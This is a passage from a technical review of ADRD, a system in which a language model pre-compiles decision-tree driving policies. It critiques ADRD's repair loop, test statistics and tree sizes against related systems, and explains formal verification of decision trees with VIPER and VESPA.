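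The whole procedure, assembled from their description, looks like this:

```text
scene   = describe(road, vehicles, traffic_rules)     # Information Module
tactics = Planner(scene, style)
code    = Coder(scene, tactics)

repeat:
    result = simulate(code)                           # Testing Module
    if result is a collision:
        report = recent paths of the car and nearby vehicles
        fault, advice = Summarizer(tactics, code, report)
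        if fault is in the tactics:
            tactics = Planner(scene, style, tactics, advice)
        code = Coder(scene, tactics, code, advice)
until the tree has converged

return code
```

Zeng and colleagues call their finished trees "converged", but they do not give a stopping rule or the number of repairs the trees needed. The exact form of the collision report is also unclear. In the printed Summarizer prompt, the part headed "Collision Reports" repeats two lines from the Coder's prompt and has no place for a report. This is probably a copying error, but anyone rebuilding the system from the paper would have to guess what input the model received.

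### Why the tactics and the code are separate

Although a model could write the Python directly from the road description, Zeng and colleagues added the intermediate step partly so that the model could handle driving first and programming afterwards. They also wanted a version of the rules that people who don't read code can check.

The separate Summarizer saves time and computation because the Planner and the Coder do not both have to revise their output after every crash. It could also prevent the wrong kind of repair. If a sound tactic fails because of a reversed inequality sign, rewriting the tactic would not fix the sign and might introduce a new fault. But this depends on a correct diagnosis. Zeng and colleagues did not measure how often the Summarizer's diagnoses were correct or test ADRD without a separate Summarizer, so the benefits are plausible but unproven.

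The split also has a drawback, because the code drives the car and can disagree with the readable tactics. In the example above, someone who read only the tactic might reasonably have believed that the car would try the right-hand lane. People have to read the code to find out what the car will do.

### Setting the style and editing the rules

The Planner's prompt also includes a driving target, such as cautious or aggressive driving. Under the cautious target, the car should first consider keeping its speed or slowing down. It may change lanes when necessary and safe, for instance when its lane is ending, but not just to go faster. It should consider accelerating or overtaking last, and only when there is a clear benefit and no added danger to anyone.

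A cautious version of the example program would probably return SLOWER instead of LANE_LEFT in the first scene, where the car was closing on a slower vehicle and the left lane was free. Such caution suits a real road better than a simulator without brakes. An aggressive target makes the model look for more chances to get ahead, and it produced a deeper tree in the researchers' comparison.

The driving style becomes part of the finished code, so a passenger who is late for a train cannot ask the program to hurry. Engineers could, however, prepare two programs and let the passenger choose.

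People can add a traffic rule or change the driving target before the loop starts, rewrite a tactic before the Coder implements it, or alter a threshold in the finished function. Zeng and colleagues compare ADRD with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which in one scene moved the car from the third lane into the more dangerous fourth. An engineer could not easily correct that choice in the network, but in ADRD they could find the condition for changing lanes and tighten it.

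That is an advantage, but the evidence for it comes from a single scene, and the researchers did not test how well people make such edits. After each crash, the Coder's prompt requires it to write out the whole function again, not just the changed part. If an engineer raises the minimum gap from 25 metres to 35 while the loop is still running, the new value will survive the next repair only if the model copies it. It is safer to put such a requirement in the driving rules from the beginning, or to edit the code once the loop has finished.

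### Programs written for a single command

Zeng and colleagues write that ADRD is, to their knowledge, the first work to combine language models with rule-based systems for driving decisions. Several earlier systems are similar.

Some language-model driving systems write a program each time a passenger asks for something. The idea came from robotics, where researchers call it "code as policy". In *LaMPilot*, Ma, Cui and colleagues treat planning as a code-writing task in which the model combines ready-made driving functions to carry out an instruction. Cui and colleagues list Talk2Drive, in which GPT-4 turned spoken commands into code for a real car. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* presents a more recent system, in which the model writes a script that switches between several motion planners as the situation develops.

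A system that calls its language model whenever a new request arrives can respond to requests nobody foresaw, but it has to wait for the model each time. ADRD's model instead has to write one program for all the traffic the car will meet, with no information about what the passenger will want.

Unlike ADRD, LaMPilot builds safety checks into the functions that the model calls, so a badly written program is less likely to omit them. highway-env's meta-actions offer little such protection. In one of DiLu's tests, the simulator carried out a command to move into a lane where another vehicle was right alongside. ADRD's generated code therefore has to contain every check for surrounding traffic.

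### Decision trees for StarCraft

ADRD's loop closely follows the earlier one in *SMAC-R1* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), where a language model writes decision trees for small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Both systems have a planner and a coder, and SMAC-R1's critic does the job of ADRD's Summarizer. SMAC-R1's planner describes each tactic under the headings "Condition to use" and "Tactic Skeleton", which also appear in ADRD's prompt, and both systems name the finished function `on_step`. Zeng and colleagues cite *SMAC-R1* as early evidence that the approach was feasible.

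The StarCraft critic receives more information than ADRD's Summarizer. After ten simulated battles, it gets the win rate, the score and the damage each side took. If the code stopped with an error, the critic gets the error trace, which shows the line that failed and the calls that led to it. It then recommends changing either the plan or the code.

In one case, the plan told units to back away from an enemy while shooting at it, but on small maps they could get stuck at the edge. The critic judged the plan sound but the code too crude. The coder then replaced a retreat towards the centre of the map with one calculated from the enemy's position.

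The planner also keeps a record of how well each skill, such as concentrating fire on one enemy, has worked. If a skill has been used $n$ times with an average score of $r$, and the latest test gives a score of $G$, the new average is

$$r' = \frac{n\,r + G}{n + 1}$$

A skill that won once by luck will lose its high score if later tests go badly. ADRD passes earlier tactics and advice back to the Planner, but Zeng and colleagues do not mention such a running score.

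The loop of criticism and repair did not always succeed. *LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a short later account of the same method, reports win rates of at least 90% on 19 of 23 maps. On the other four, which were evidently hard enough to stall the loop, the model never produced a winning program within the permitted number of attempts.

### What sets off a repair

ADRD's repairs respond to collisions. A fault that never causes a collision during testing produces no report, so the Summarizer has nothing to diagnose.

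For example, the published lane-change tactic applies only when the gap is short and closing fast, so, like time to collision, it does not detect tailgating when the car matches the speed of the one ahead. The illustrative function returns IDLE in that case. If the simulated drivers seldom brake hard, the program could complete every test while following too closely. Another tactic in the real ADRD might cover this case, but no one could tell from collision reports alone whether one was missing.

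The same applies to needless lane changes, cutting in front of other drivers and driving slowly on an empty road. The Planner's prompt calls for efficient driving, but Zeng and colleagues do not describe any report to the model about inefficient driving.

The best evidence that this choice of feedback matters comes from *LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024), which ADRD does not cite. More than a year before ADRD appeared, LangProp used GPT-3.5 to write and improve driving code and tested it in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator. The finished code ran without the model, so LangProp was already a pre-compiled policy in the same sense as ADRD. This undercuts the claim that ADRD came first, unless "rule-based system" means something narrower than decision code.

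LangProp improves code in much the same way that a neural network is trained. It keeps several versions of the program and scores each one on many examples by comparing its choice of speed and steering with that of an expert driving program. The language model then rewrites the best versions, using the examples on which they did worst and any error messages. LangProp keeps the versions with higher average scores for the next round.

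When Ishida and colleagues used only recordings of the expert's driving, the resulting program scored zero on the test routes because the car never moved. The reason was visible in the code, which chose a speed of zero whenever the car's speed was already close to zero, so a stopped car could never start. The rule still scored well because it agreed with most of the recordings, in which a car standing still at one moment was usually still there at the next.

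The stationary car had not hit anything, so a system that looked only for collisions would have found nothing to repair. LangProp let the program drive during training and compared its choices with the expert's in the same place. It also penalised a program for any violation, such as a collision, in the following two seconds, and made examples of violations 100 times as likely to be selected for training. With the same language model, the best program reached a driving score of 80.9 out of 100 on the test routes, compared with 95.2 for LangProp's own hand-written expert. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each violation.

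Another way to find more faults is to search for them deliberately. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *RL-LLM-DT* by training a neural network to beat a decision tree at simulated curling, a game in which two sides take turns sliding four stones each towards a target. Whenever the network succeeded, a language model analysed the lost games to explain the defeats and redesigned the tree, and the network then trained against the new version. This continued until the network could find no more weaknesses or the language model could make no more improvements. The final tree ranked first among 34 curling programs on Jidi, an online competition platform.

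ADRD finds a weakness in its tree only if ordinary simulated traffic exposes it. An opponent trained to cause crashes would soon discover that a tailgating car crashes when the vehicle in front brakes. The method would need some adjustment for driving, because an opponent on the road could ram a car that had done nothing wrong, whereas every defeat in curling is a reason to look for a better strategy. Researchers would have to restrict the other vehicles to behaviour that a good driver could be expected to handle. Even then, a search that found no weaknesses would not prove that the tree was safe.

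Later work applies a similar approach to competitive games, such as sumo wrestling between simulated robots. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which cites ADRD, notes that rewriting a program can make it worse, either because the latest matches were misleading or because the language model made a mistake. A separate step uses error traces to fix code that won't run. A revised program then has to win more than 60% of its matches against a pool of strong earlier programs before it can join the pool.

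| System | Task | What the model sees before a repair | When the repairs end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangProp (Ishida and colleagues) | Driving in CARLA | Worst-scoring examples, error messages | End of training; the best average score wins |
| SMAC-R1 (Deng and colleagues) | StarCraft battles | Win rate, damage, error traces | A winning program, or the limit on attempts |
| RL-LLM-DT (Lin and colleagues) | Curling | Games lost to a trained opponent | No more weaknesses found, or no better tree |
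| ADRD (Zeng and colleagues) | Driving in highway-env | Collision reports | No stated rule |
| PolicyEvolve (Lv and colleagues) | Competitive games | Match records, error traces | Over 60% wins against earlier programs, in each round |

Driving has no direct equivalent of a win rate, but ADRD's developers could use a similar test by running each repaired tree on a fixed set of traffic scenes, including every earlier crash, and rejecting it if it did worse than the previous version. If they also recorded following distances and near misses, the Summarizer would have data to analyze before a crash happened.

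## What ADRD's tests show about safety, speed and readability

In highway-env, ADRD's finished programs drove longer without an accident than DiLu or a conventional reinforcement learning system, and they chose each action almost instantly. These results show that a language model can write usable rules for simulated traffic in advance. They are weaker evidence that such rules lead to better driving than live reasoning does, because ADRD's lead over DiLu was small in two of the three settings.

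### Driving times

Zeng and colleagues tested the systems on three simulated motorways: four lanes with a vehicle density of 2.0 ("normal"), five lanes at 2.5 ("hard") and six lanes at 3.0 ("extreme"). Density is a highway-env setting for how many vehicles share each stretch of lane. The Farama Foundation lists its default as 1. Each system drove in 20 randomised scenarios on each motorway and gave one command per second. ADRD and DiLu both used o3-mini.

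The third system trained for 90,000 decisions using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes a neural network in small, limited steps towards actions that earn more reward. The main measure was safe driving time, which is how long a system drove before a collision, another dangerous event or the time limit.

| Setting | PPO | DiLu | ADRD | ADRD's lead over DiLu |
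|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.90 s | 23.00 s | 25.15 s | 9% |
| Hard | 8.60 s | 16.00 s | 16.75 s | 5% |
| Extreme | 5.50 s | 10.10 s | 13.55 s | 34% |

ADRD's lead over DiLu might be due to luck, though its lead over PPO is too large for that. In the hard setting, ADRD's and DiLu's averages differ by 0.75 seconds, or 15 seconds across 20 drives. A single drive that lasted 30 seconds instead of 15 would account for the difference.

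Zeng and colleagues reported no measure of spread, but DiLu's original tests suggest how much drives can vary. In one set-up that Wen and colleagues tried, the shortest drive lasted 5 steps, about a quarter ended within 8, and at least a quarter reached the limit of 30. If single drives have a standard deviation $s$ of about 10 seconds, the standard error of the difference between two averages of $n = 20$ drives is

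$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 10\sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 3.2 \text{ seconds}$$

Researchers usually look for a gap of about two standard errors. The first two gaps are smaller than one standard error, and the third is slightly larger than one. ADRD came out ahead all three times, but that would happen one time in eight if the systems were equally good. If both systems faced the same 20 scenarios, comparing them drive by drive could detect a smaller difference, but this would require the individual results.

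The 20 scenarios also capture only variation in traffic, not differences between generated programs. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many programs they generated for each setting, so an unusually good or bad program could have shifted the averages.

The averages also don't show how many drives ended early. Zeng and colleagues do not state the time limit, but *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 30 seconds in comparing its own system with these results. At that limit, 20 full-length drives would total 600 seconds. ADRD's drives totalled 503 seconds in the normal setting, so at least four must have ended early. In the extreme setting they totalled 271 seconds, so at least 11 did. If the limit was longer, both minimums would be higher.

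### How strong the competitors were

DiLu may be able to perform better than it did in these tests. Zeng and colleagues gave it three memories for each decision, whereas Wen and colleagues got their best results with five. When Wen and colleagues stored 40 memories but put only three in the prompt, the median drive lasted 27 of the 30 steps. Zeng and colleagues do not say how many memories DiLu had stored.

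The minimum speed of 20 metres per second could have hurt DiLu's results too. In one of DiLu's original worked cases, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, so DiLu could probably slow down further in its own tests. Zeng and colleagues do not mention giving DiLu the warning about brakes that ADRD's Planner received.

PPO was an easier baseline to beat. The researchers gave it a plain neural network whose input is a list of the positions, speeds and headings of the car and its seven nearest neighbours. According to Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, plain networks with this kind of input tend to learn reasonable but sub-optimal driving. If two vehicles swap places in the list, the network receives a different input for the same scene and has to learn the right response again. Networks that ignore the order of the list avoid this problem.

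PPO also had little training. GRAD, the reinforcement learning system in DiLu's original tests, had several times as much. Longer training can make a large difference even with simple inputs. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, a system with a different learning method and only four input numbers avoided collisions in 63% of drives after 20,000 training steps and in 89% after 50,000. One lightly trained network is too little evidence for Zeng and colleagues to treat PPO's poor results as a sign of the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

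LA-RL gives a further reason for doubt because it uses PPO to train a language model that takes part in every decision. The model, SmolLM2, has only 135 million parameters. It takes in a description of the traffic and feeds a small network that chooses whether to change lanes, rather than writing an answer. A separate planner then controls steering and acceleration, with constraints meant to keep the car a safe distance from other vehicles.

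Shu and colleagues report average driving times of 29.33, 27.88 and 24.38 seconds in three settings, compared with ADRD's published 25.15, 16.75 and 13.55. Each decision took about 0.028 seconds. Their third setting had five lanes instead of six, and their planner could brake in ways that ADRD's commands did not allow, so the comparison doesn't establish that keeping a language model in the loop is better. The results still show a lot of room for improvement in these settings.

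### Slow cars and missing brakes

Safe driving time does not measure how fast the car goes. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, the language model Gemma3-12B drove without a collision in 94% of runs in one highway-env scenario. It never changed lanes, and it scored 0.05 for speed on a scale where 0 means 20 metres per second or less and 1 means at least 30, although its instructions were to drive at about 30 metres per second when that was safe. Zeng and colleagues do not report speeds for ADRD or say whether the programs in the main tests had a cautious or an aggressive driving target.

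Driving slowly is less effective when the road is busy. One of the PPO systems that Shu and colleagues tested rarely changed lanes, and it completed 94% of its drives in light traffic but only 22% in medium traffic. So ADRD probably did more than drive at the minimum speed, but the lack of figures for its speed and lane changes leaves this uncertain.

Because the car could not slow below 72 km/h, the tests mostly measured how well each system found gaps at motorway speeds. A real driver who found no gap would brake. Being able to slow down further would presumably have prevented some crashes for all three systems, which could have narrowed or widened ADRD's lead.

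### Response times and the paused simulator

DiLu took an average of 14.33 seconds per decision in the normal setting, 12.42 in the hard one and 12.67 in the extreme one, mostly because it had to wait for o3-mini to respond. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 358, 311 and 317 metres in those times. ADRD took less than a microsecond, in which the car would travel at most 0.025 millimetres. PPO took 0.2 milliseconds, in which it would travel five millimetres.

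The simulated cars covered none of this distance while DiLu was working. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*, simulated time moves forward only when a program calls the function `step(action)`. Each call runs the traffic for one second of simulated time, in 15 small steps by default, and the traffic then stops until the next call. DiLu's average drive of 23 simulated seconds in the normal setting would have taken about five and a half minutes in real time, with the traffic stopped for nearly all of it.

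ADRD's speed therefore did not contribute to its longer driving times. In traffic that kept moving while it reasoned, DiLu would have done far worse, since each command would have arrived a dozen or more seconds late. Experiments with video games show how much such delays can matter. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per reply, with Jev, a model that scores a list of possible actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each reply, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev.

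Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it, which raised Jev's average to 24.19. Like pre-compilation, this moves the slow reasoning to before play, although a model still makes every decision during play. They kept new instructions only if the score improved on separate validation games. In two of the six games, the second round of instructions did worse than the first, so they discarded it.

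ADRD is faster, but its figure covers only the time to run the finished function. It excludes the time spent writing and repairing the program, and the time a real car would need to detect the surrounding vehicles, whereas Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds include processing camera images. The difference between a microsecond and PPO's 0.2 milliseconds also doesn't matter in practice when the car needs one command per second.

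### Why ADRD's win leaves a possible loss unmeasured

Even a large and certain lead over DiLu would not prove that a fixed program loses nothing. Let $\Delta$ be the average advantage of live reasoning over the program, and let $p$ be the share of traffic situations that are rare scenes. Then

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{routine}} + p\,\Delta_{\text{rare}}$$

ADRD's tests estimate only $\Delta_{\text{routine}}$. Every system received exact positions and speeds for the surrounding vehicles, either as numbers or as sentences. The simulator contains no unusual hazards, such as a mattress on the road, where live reasoning should help most, so even a large $\Delta_{\text{rare}}$ would not have affected the results.

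ADRD could also have a longer average driving time than DiLu and still crash in several ordinary traffic scenarios that DiLu survives. To find such cases, researchers would have to start both systems from identical positions and list the scenarios in which only ADRD crashed.

Zeng and colleagues write that ADRD generalises well, but they do not report testing a finished tree in a new setting. Wen and colleagues tested DiLu's memories this way, and Shu and colleagues trained their system on four lanes before testing it on five. A change in traffic density is much smaller than the appearance of a mattress in the road, but it is unclear how well ADRD's fixed rules would handle even that.

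### How large the trees became

The programs became harder to read as traffic grew denser. Zeng and colleagues measured three trees for an aggressive driving style on a four-lane road. The fourth column below is calculated from the fact that a tree with $N$ nodes has $N-1$ branches, since exactly one branch leads to each node except the first.

| Density | Nodes | Branches listed | Branches in a true tree | Depth |
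|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 56 | 48 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 68 | 64 | 34 |

The researchers chose light traffic here so that the programs would mostly avoid collisions. The paper gives no such counts for the main tests, which used densities from 2.0 to 3.0. The programs in those tests may therefore be larger than those in the table, although a cautious driving target could have kept them small.

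Two of the three rows list more branches than a tree of that size can have. The depth of 34 is also impossible if every test has two outcomes that lead to separate nodes. A path with $d$ tests then needs at least $2d + 1$ nodes: the tests, the endpoint, and one node for the outcome not taken at each test. A path with 34 tests needs at least 69 nodes, but the tree has 65. If the depth includes the endpoint, the path has 33 tests and still needs at least 67 nodes.

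Zeng and colleagues do not define what they counted. The numbers would make more sense if they described a flowchart of the code, in which separate paths can rejoin and some boxes have only one exit. In that case, the first diagram has eight more connections than a tree would, and the third has four more. The growth in depth is probably real, but the exact figures are a poor basis for comparing ADRD with other decision trees.

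### When a person can still follow the program

Tracing one decision is much easier than understanding a whole program. An engineer can find out why the car changed lanes at a particular moment by running through the tests with the recorded inputs, which is tedious but possible with 34 tests. To know what the car will do in general, the engineer has to keep all the paths in mind. In a long chain of `elif` conditions, for example, the last rule applies only when every earlier condition has failed, so nobody can understand it by reading that line alone.

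Paths that rejoin make this worse. Suppose a program runs ten yes/no tests in a row, each of which may adjust a safety margin, before it chooses an action. The code could fit on one page but would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, routes through it. A program stays readable when it has few tests, familiar quantities with clear units, and rules that can be understood without reading many others.

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about their decision trees. They accept that large trees are hard for end users to interpret, but argue that people can still read parts of them and that experts can formally verify the whole. They planned a study of whether users could work out a tree's decisions by hand. Researchers could usefully test ADRD in the same way, by showing engineers a program and a new traffic scene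 and asking them to predict the next command.

### Tests that do not matter

Even a short path can give a misleading explanation, because it may contain tests that had no bearing on the decision. Consider this invented program:

```python
if obs.gap_ahead < 20:      # metres
    return "SLOWER"
if obs.lane_ends:
    return "SLOWER"
return "IDLE"
```

Suppose the gap is 50 metres and the lane is ending. The program always returns SLOWER when the lane ends, regardless of the gap. But the path to SLOWER includes both the gap being at least 20 metres and the lane ending, so someone who reads it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the car slowed down partly because it had plenty of room.

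Better design can't always remove such tests. The program above needs to check both variables, and if it checked the lane first, the irrelevant test would appear on the other path. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even optimal decision trees can have this problem. It also shows experimentally that a path can contain many more irrelevant tests than relevant ones.

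After a decision, a computer can remove unnecessary conditions from the explanation. It drops one condition at a time from the path and checks whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the same action in every possible state. If they do, it leaves that condition out. Zeng and colleagues do not describe this step, which would be especially useful for the tree with a depth of 34.

### Whether readable policies drive worse

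ADRD's tests can't show how much performance is lost by using readable rules, because they include no well-trained neural network for comparison. Paleja and colleagues measured this loss more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, in which each branching point checks one variable and each endpoint holds a short formula for controls such as steering.

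Reinforcement learning normally improves a policy through many tiny adjustments. This works badly with yes/no tests, since a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect on the outcome. Earlier researchers had therefore trained trees with soft tests:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot x - b)}}$$

Here $x$ contains the input variables and $w$ their weights, $b$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ controls how sharp the test is. The result $y$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the "yes" branch counts. To make the tree readable after training, those researchers kept only the variable with the largest weight in each test and turned the result into a plain yes or no.

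That conversion can ruin a policy. In a highway-env task where the car had to stay in a curving lane, one soft tree scored 464.7 before conversion and about −43,500 afterwards. Paleja and colleagues avoided the problem by using yes/no tests throughout training, with a smooth approximation only for calculating the adjustments. Their trees for the same task had 16 endpoints:

| Policy | Parameters | Score ± standard error |
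|---|---|---|
| Tree with a fixed output at each endpoint | 61 | 374.2 ± 55.8 |
| Tree with two-input formulas | 125 | 458.5 ± 6.3 |
| Tree with formulas that use all 12 inputs | 253 | 476.6 ± 3.1 |
| Large neural network | 69,377 | 478.2 ± 6.7 |

The tree with two-input formulas scored about 4% less than the large network. The tree with fixed outputs scored about 22% less, although that result is uncertain. ADRD's trees also have a fixed output at each endpoint, but that output is a command such as LANE_LEFT, which a built-in controller turns into smooth steering. Fixed outputs could therefore reduce ADRD's performance much less.

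Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks by 33% in another task, set on a ring road with several lanes. That figure compares the trees with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. The best of the three was only about 3% behind the trees, so using a readable model apparently didn't reduce performance on this task.

In the more recent *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote and repeatedly improved Python programs for landing a simulated spacecraft. The best program was 59 lines long and divided the descent into three phases by height. It landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a PPO network with about 10,000 parameters. However, its average reward was 144, against 214 for PPO, because it tended either to land well or to fail completely.

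The gap in landing rates, 70% versus 60%, may mean little. Guo and colleagues scored each program over ten attempts during the search, and if the success rates also come from ten attempts, they differ by one landing. Results also varied greatly between runs of the search. In a shorter version with about 45 calls to the model, the average reward over five runs was 66.6, with a spread of 56.1. This variation is another reason to want results from several ADRD programs per setting.

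Paleja and colleagues also used a spacecraft landing task, with continuous engine controls instead of four fixed commands. A score above 200 counted as a successful landing. A tree with eight endpoints scored 190 when each formula used one input, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all inputs. The large neural network scored 299. Adding endpoints improved the score only slightly. A designer could use these results to choose the simplest tree that lands reliably.

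Zeng and colleagues' data do not allow the same choice for ADRD, because their three measured trees come from three different traffic densities. To find out how much safety is lost by keeping programs readable, they could limit programs to, say, 10, 20 and 30 tests per path and compare how long each one drives safely in the same traffic.

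## Proving that a decision tree is safe: VIPER and VESPA

Zeng and colleagues tested ADRD's programs in simulated traffic but did not prove them safe. A program could pass every test and still contain a branch that causes a crash in an untested scene. A proof of safety would rule out such a branch, as long as the traffic meets the proof's assumptions.

Some properties are harder to prove than others. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise verification, which checks single decisions, from multi-step verification, which checks where a series of decisions can lead. Avoiding collisions is a multi-step property, and they say the main obstacle to proving such properties is that the number of possible states grows rapidly.

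### VIPER: copying a neural network into a tree

An early demonstration that decision trees make this easier came from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They started with a neural network that already performed a task well and trained a tree to copy it, because existing tools could check a tree far more easily. Their algorithm, VIPER, works like this:

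1. The network performs the task, and VIPER records the states it meets and the action it takes in each.
2. A standard learning algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree performs the task. Its mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, so VIPER records what the network would have done there and adds these examples to the collection.
4. VIPER fits a new tree to the larger collection and repeats the process, keeping the best tree.

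Some copying errors matter more than others. On an empty road, all five meta-actions lead to much the same result, but behind a braking lorry the wrong one may end the drive. VIPER therefore favours examples from states $s$ with a large value of

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network can expect from that state and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. This made the trees much smaller. A tree that played the video game Pong perfectly needed 769 nodes with the weighting and 7,967 without it.

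Bastani and colleagues could not prove that this tree would always win, because they had no exact model of the game. They instead used a simplified version in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle has to stop it from hitting the floor. The tree for this version had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. They then wrote the ball's movement and the tree's choices as equations and inequalities, and used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such conditions, to look for a case in which the paddle missed.

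Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, so copying the network into a tree had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues tried adding a test at the top of the tree and, separately, making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 proved that with either change the tree would never lose.

The proof covers games of any length, although Z3 checked only a limited number of steps. The ball starts in the top half of the screen. Its vertical speed is at least 1 and the screen is 20 units high, so it must return to the top half within 40 steps if the paddle doesn't miss. The same argument then applies again.

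Their proof for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance an upright pole, was much weaker. A tree with three nodes kept the pole up in every test, but Z3 proved only that the pole would stay up for the first ten steps in a simplified, linear model of its movement.

VIPER's tree only approximates the network, so a proof about one does not apply to the other. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to convert certain networks into trees that always choose the same action as the network. Engineers can then verify the tree and use the network to drive. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree on one small task and twice as fast on CartPole. But each test in these trees combines all the inputs, which makes the trees much harder to read than ADRD's.

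### How VESPA follows every possible state

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extend such proofs to many more steps and use failed proofs to improve the tree. Their method is reachability analysis. If $S_i$ is the set of states the system could be in after $i$ steps, $\pi(s)$ is the action the tree chooses in state $s$, and $f$ is the model of what happens next, then

$$S_{i+1} = \{ f(s, \pi(s)) \mid s \in S_i \}$$

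The calculation begins with the set $S_0$ of all permitted starting states. If none of the sets $S_0, \dots, S_n$ contains an unsafe state, the tree is safe for $n$ steps from any permitted starting state.

A computer can't apply this equation to states one at a time, because a range of distances contains infinitely many values. VESPA instead works with boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A decision tree suits this well. Every test compares one variable with a threshold, so the states that lead to any one endpoint, or leaf, also form a box. At each step, VESPA cuts the current boxes along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece belongs to a single leaf. It applies that leaf's action to the whole piece and calculates a new box that contains every possible result. In symbols,

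$$\mathcal{S}_{i+1} = \text{Reduce}\Big(\bigcup_{b \in \mathcal{S}_i} \bigcup_{j=1}^{L} \{\hat f(b \cap R_j, a_j)\}\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}_i$ is the collection of boxes after $i$ steps, $R_j$ is the region belonging to leaf $j$, $a_j$ is that leaf's action, and $L$ is the number of leaves. "Reduce" removes duplicates and any box that lies inside another with the same action.

The hat on $\hat f$ marks an over-approximation: the new box may include states the system can't reach. Suppose the gap to another car is between 40 and 50 metres and is closing at between 4 and 6 metres per second. A second later, the gap is between 34 and 46 metres. The new box includes a gap of 34 metres closing at 4 metres per second, which is impossible, because only a car closing at 6 could have come that near. Such extra states can make VESPA report a safe system as "unsafe", but they can't make it miss a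 real violation, so a "safe" verdict is a proof.

### A worked proof

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second behind another doing 25, and the gap is somewhere between 40 and 50 metres. The car chooses an action once per second using this invented tree:

```python
if gap < 30:          # metres
    return "SLOW"     # match the 25 m/s of the car ahead
return "KEEP"         # stay at 30 m/s
```

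KEEP shrinks the gap by 5 metres per step, and SLOW holds it constant. The property to prove is that the gap never falls below 25 metres.

| Step | Possible gaps (m) | What the tree does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 50 | KEEP everywhere |
| 1 | 35 to 45 | KEEP everywhere |
| 2 | 30 to 40 | KEEP everywhere |
| 3 | 25 to 35 | SLOW below 30, KEEP from 30 up |
| 4 | 25 to 30 | SLOW below 30, KEEP at exactly 30 |
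| 5 | 25 to just under 30 | SLOW everywhere |

At step 3, the threshold splits the range in two. Gaps from 25 to just under 30 metres stay the same, while gaps from 30 to 35 shrink to between 25 and 30. From step 5 onwards the range no longer changes, so the gap never falls below 25 metres.

The proof would fail if the property required a minimum gap of 26 metres, because any gap from 30 to just under 31 metres at step 2 falls below 26 at step 3. VESPA would trace these violations back to gaps from 35 to just under 36 metres at step 1 and from 40 to just under 41 at the start. It would then train the tree further, starting about half of the practice runs in the problem region. Here the training would need to raise the threshold from 30 metres to 31. Verifying the tree again would show whether it had done so.

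VESPA goes back several steps because a practice run that began at the moment of failure would start too late for the tree to correct anything. Ordinary training starts from random states, so it might rarely reach the few that lead to failure.

### When the car ahead brakes

The proof above depends on the claim that SLOW holds the gap constant, which is true only while the car ahead keeps its speed. Suppose the gap started at 41 metres and has shrunk to 26, and both cars are now travelling at 25 metres per second. The car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the tree goes on returning SLOW, which keeps the following car at 25. After $t$ seconds the gap is

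$$26 - \tfrac{1}{2}(6)t^2 = 26 - 3t^2$$

The gap between the cars is 23 metres after one second and 14 metres after two, and they collide just before the third. The calculation in the table was correct only for traffic in which nobody brakes.

To cover braking, the model has to allow for a range $W$ of things the other driver might do:

$$S_{i+1} = \{ f(s, \pi(s), w) \mid s \in S_i,\; w \in W \}$$

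Each state also has to include both cars' speeds, because the gap alone no longer determines what happens next. With these changes, reachability analysis would reveal the collision and show that the tree is unsafe. A safe tree would need an action that brakes hard enough and a following distance that depends on speed.

Such a proof is possible for a simple road. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) considers two cars in a single straight lane, either of which may brake or accelerate at any time. It proves that the cars never collide, however long the trip, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous movement. The proof assumes limits on speed, reaction time and how hard each car can brake.

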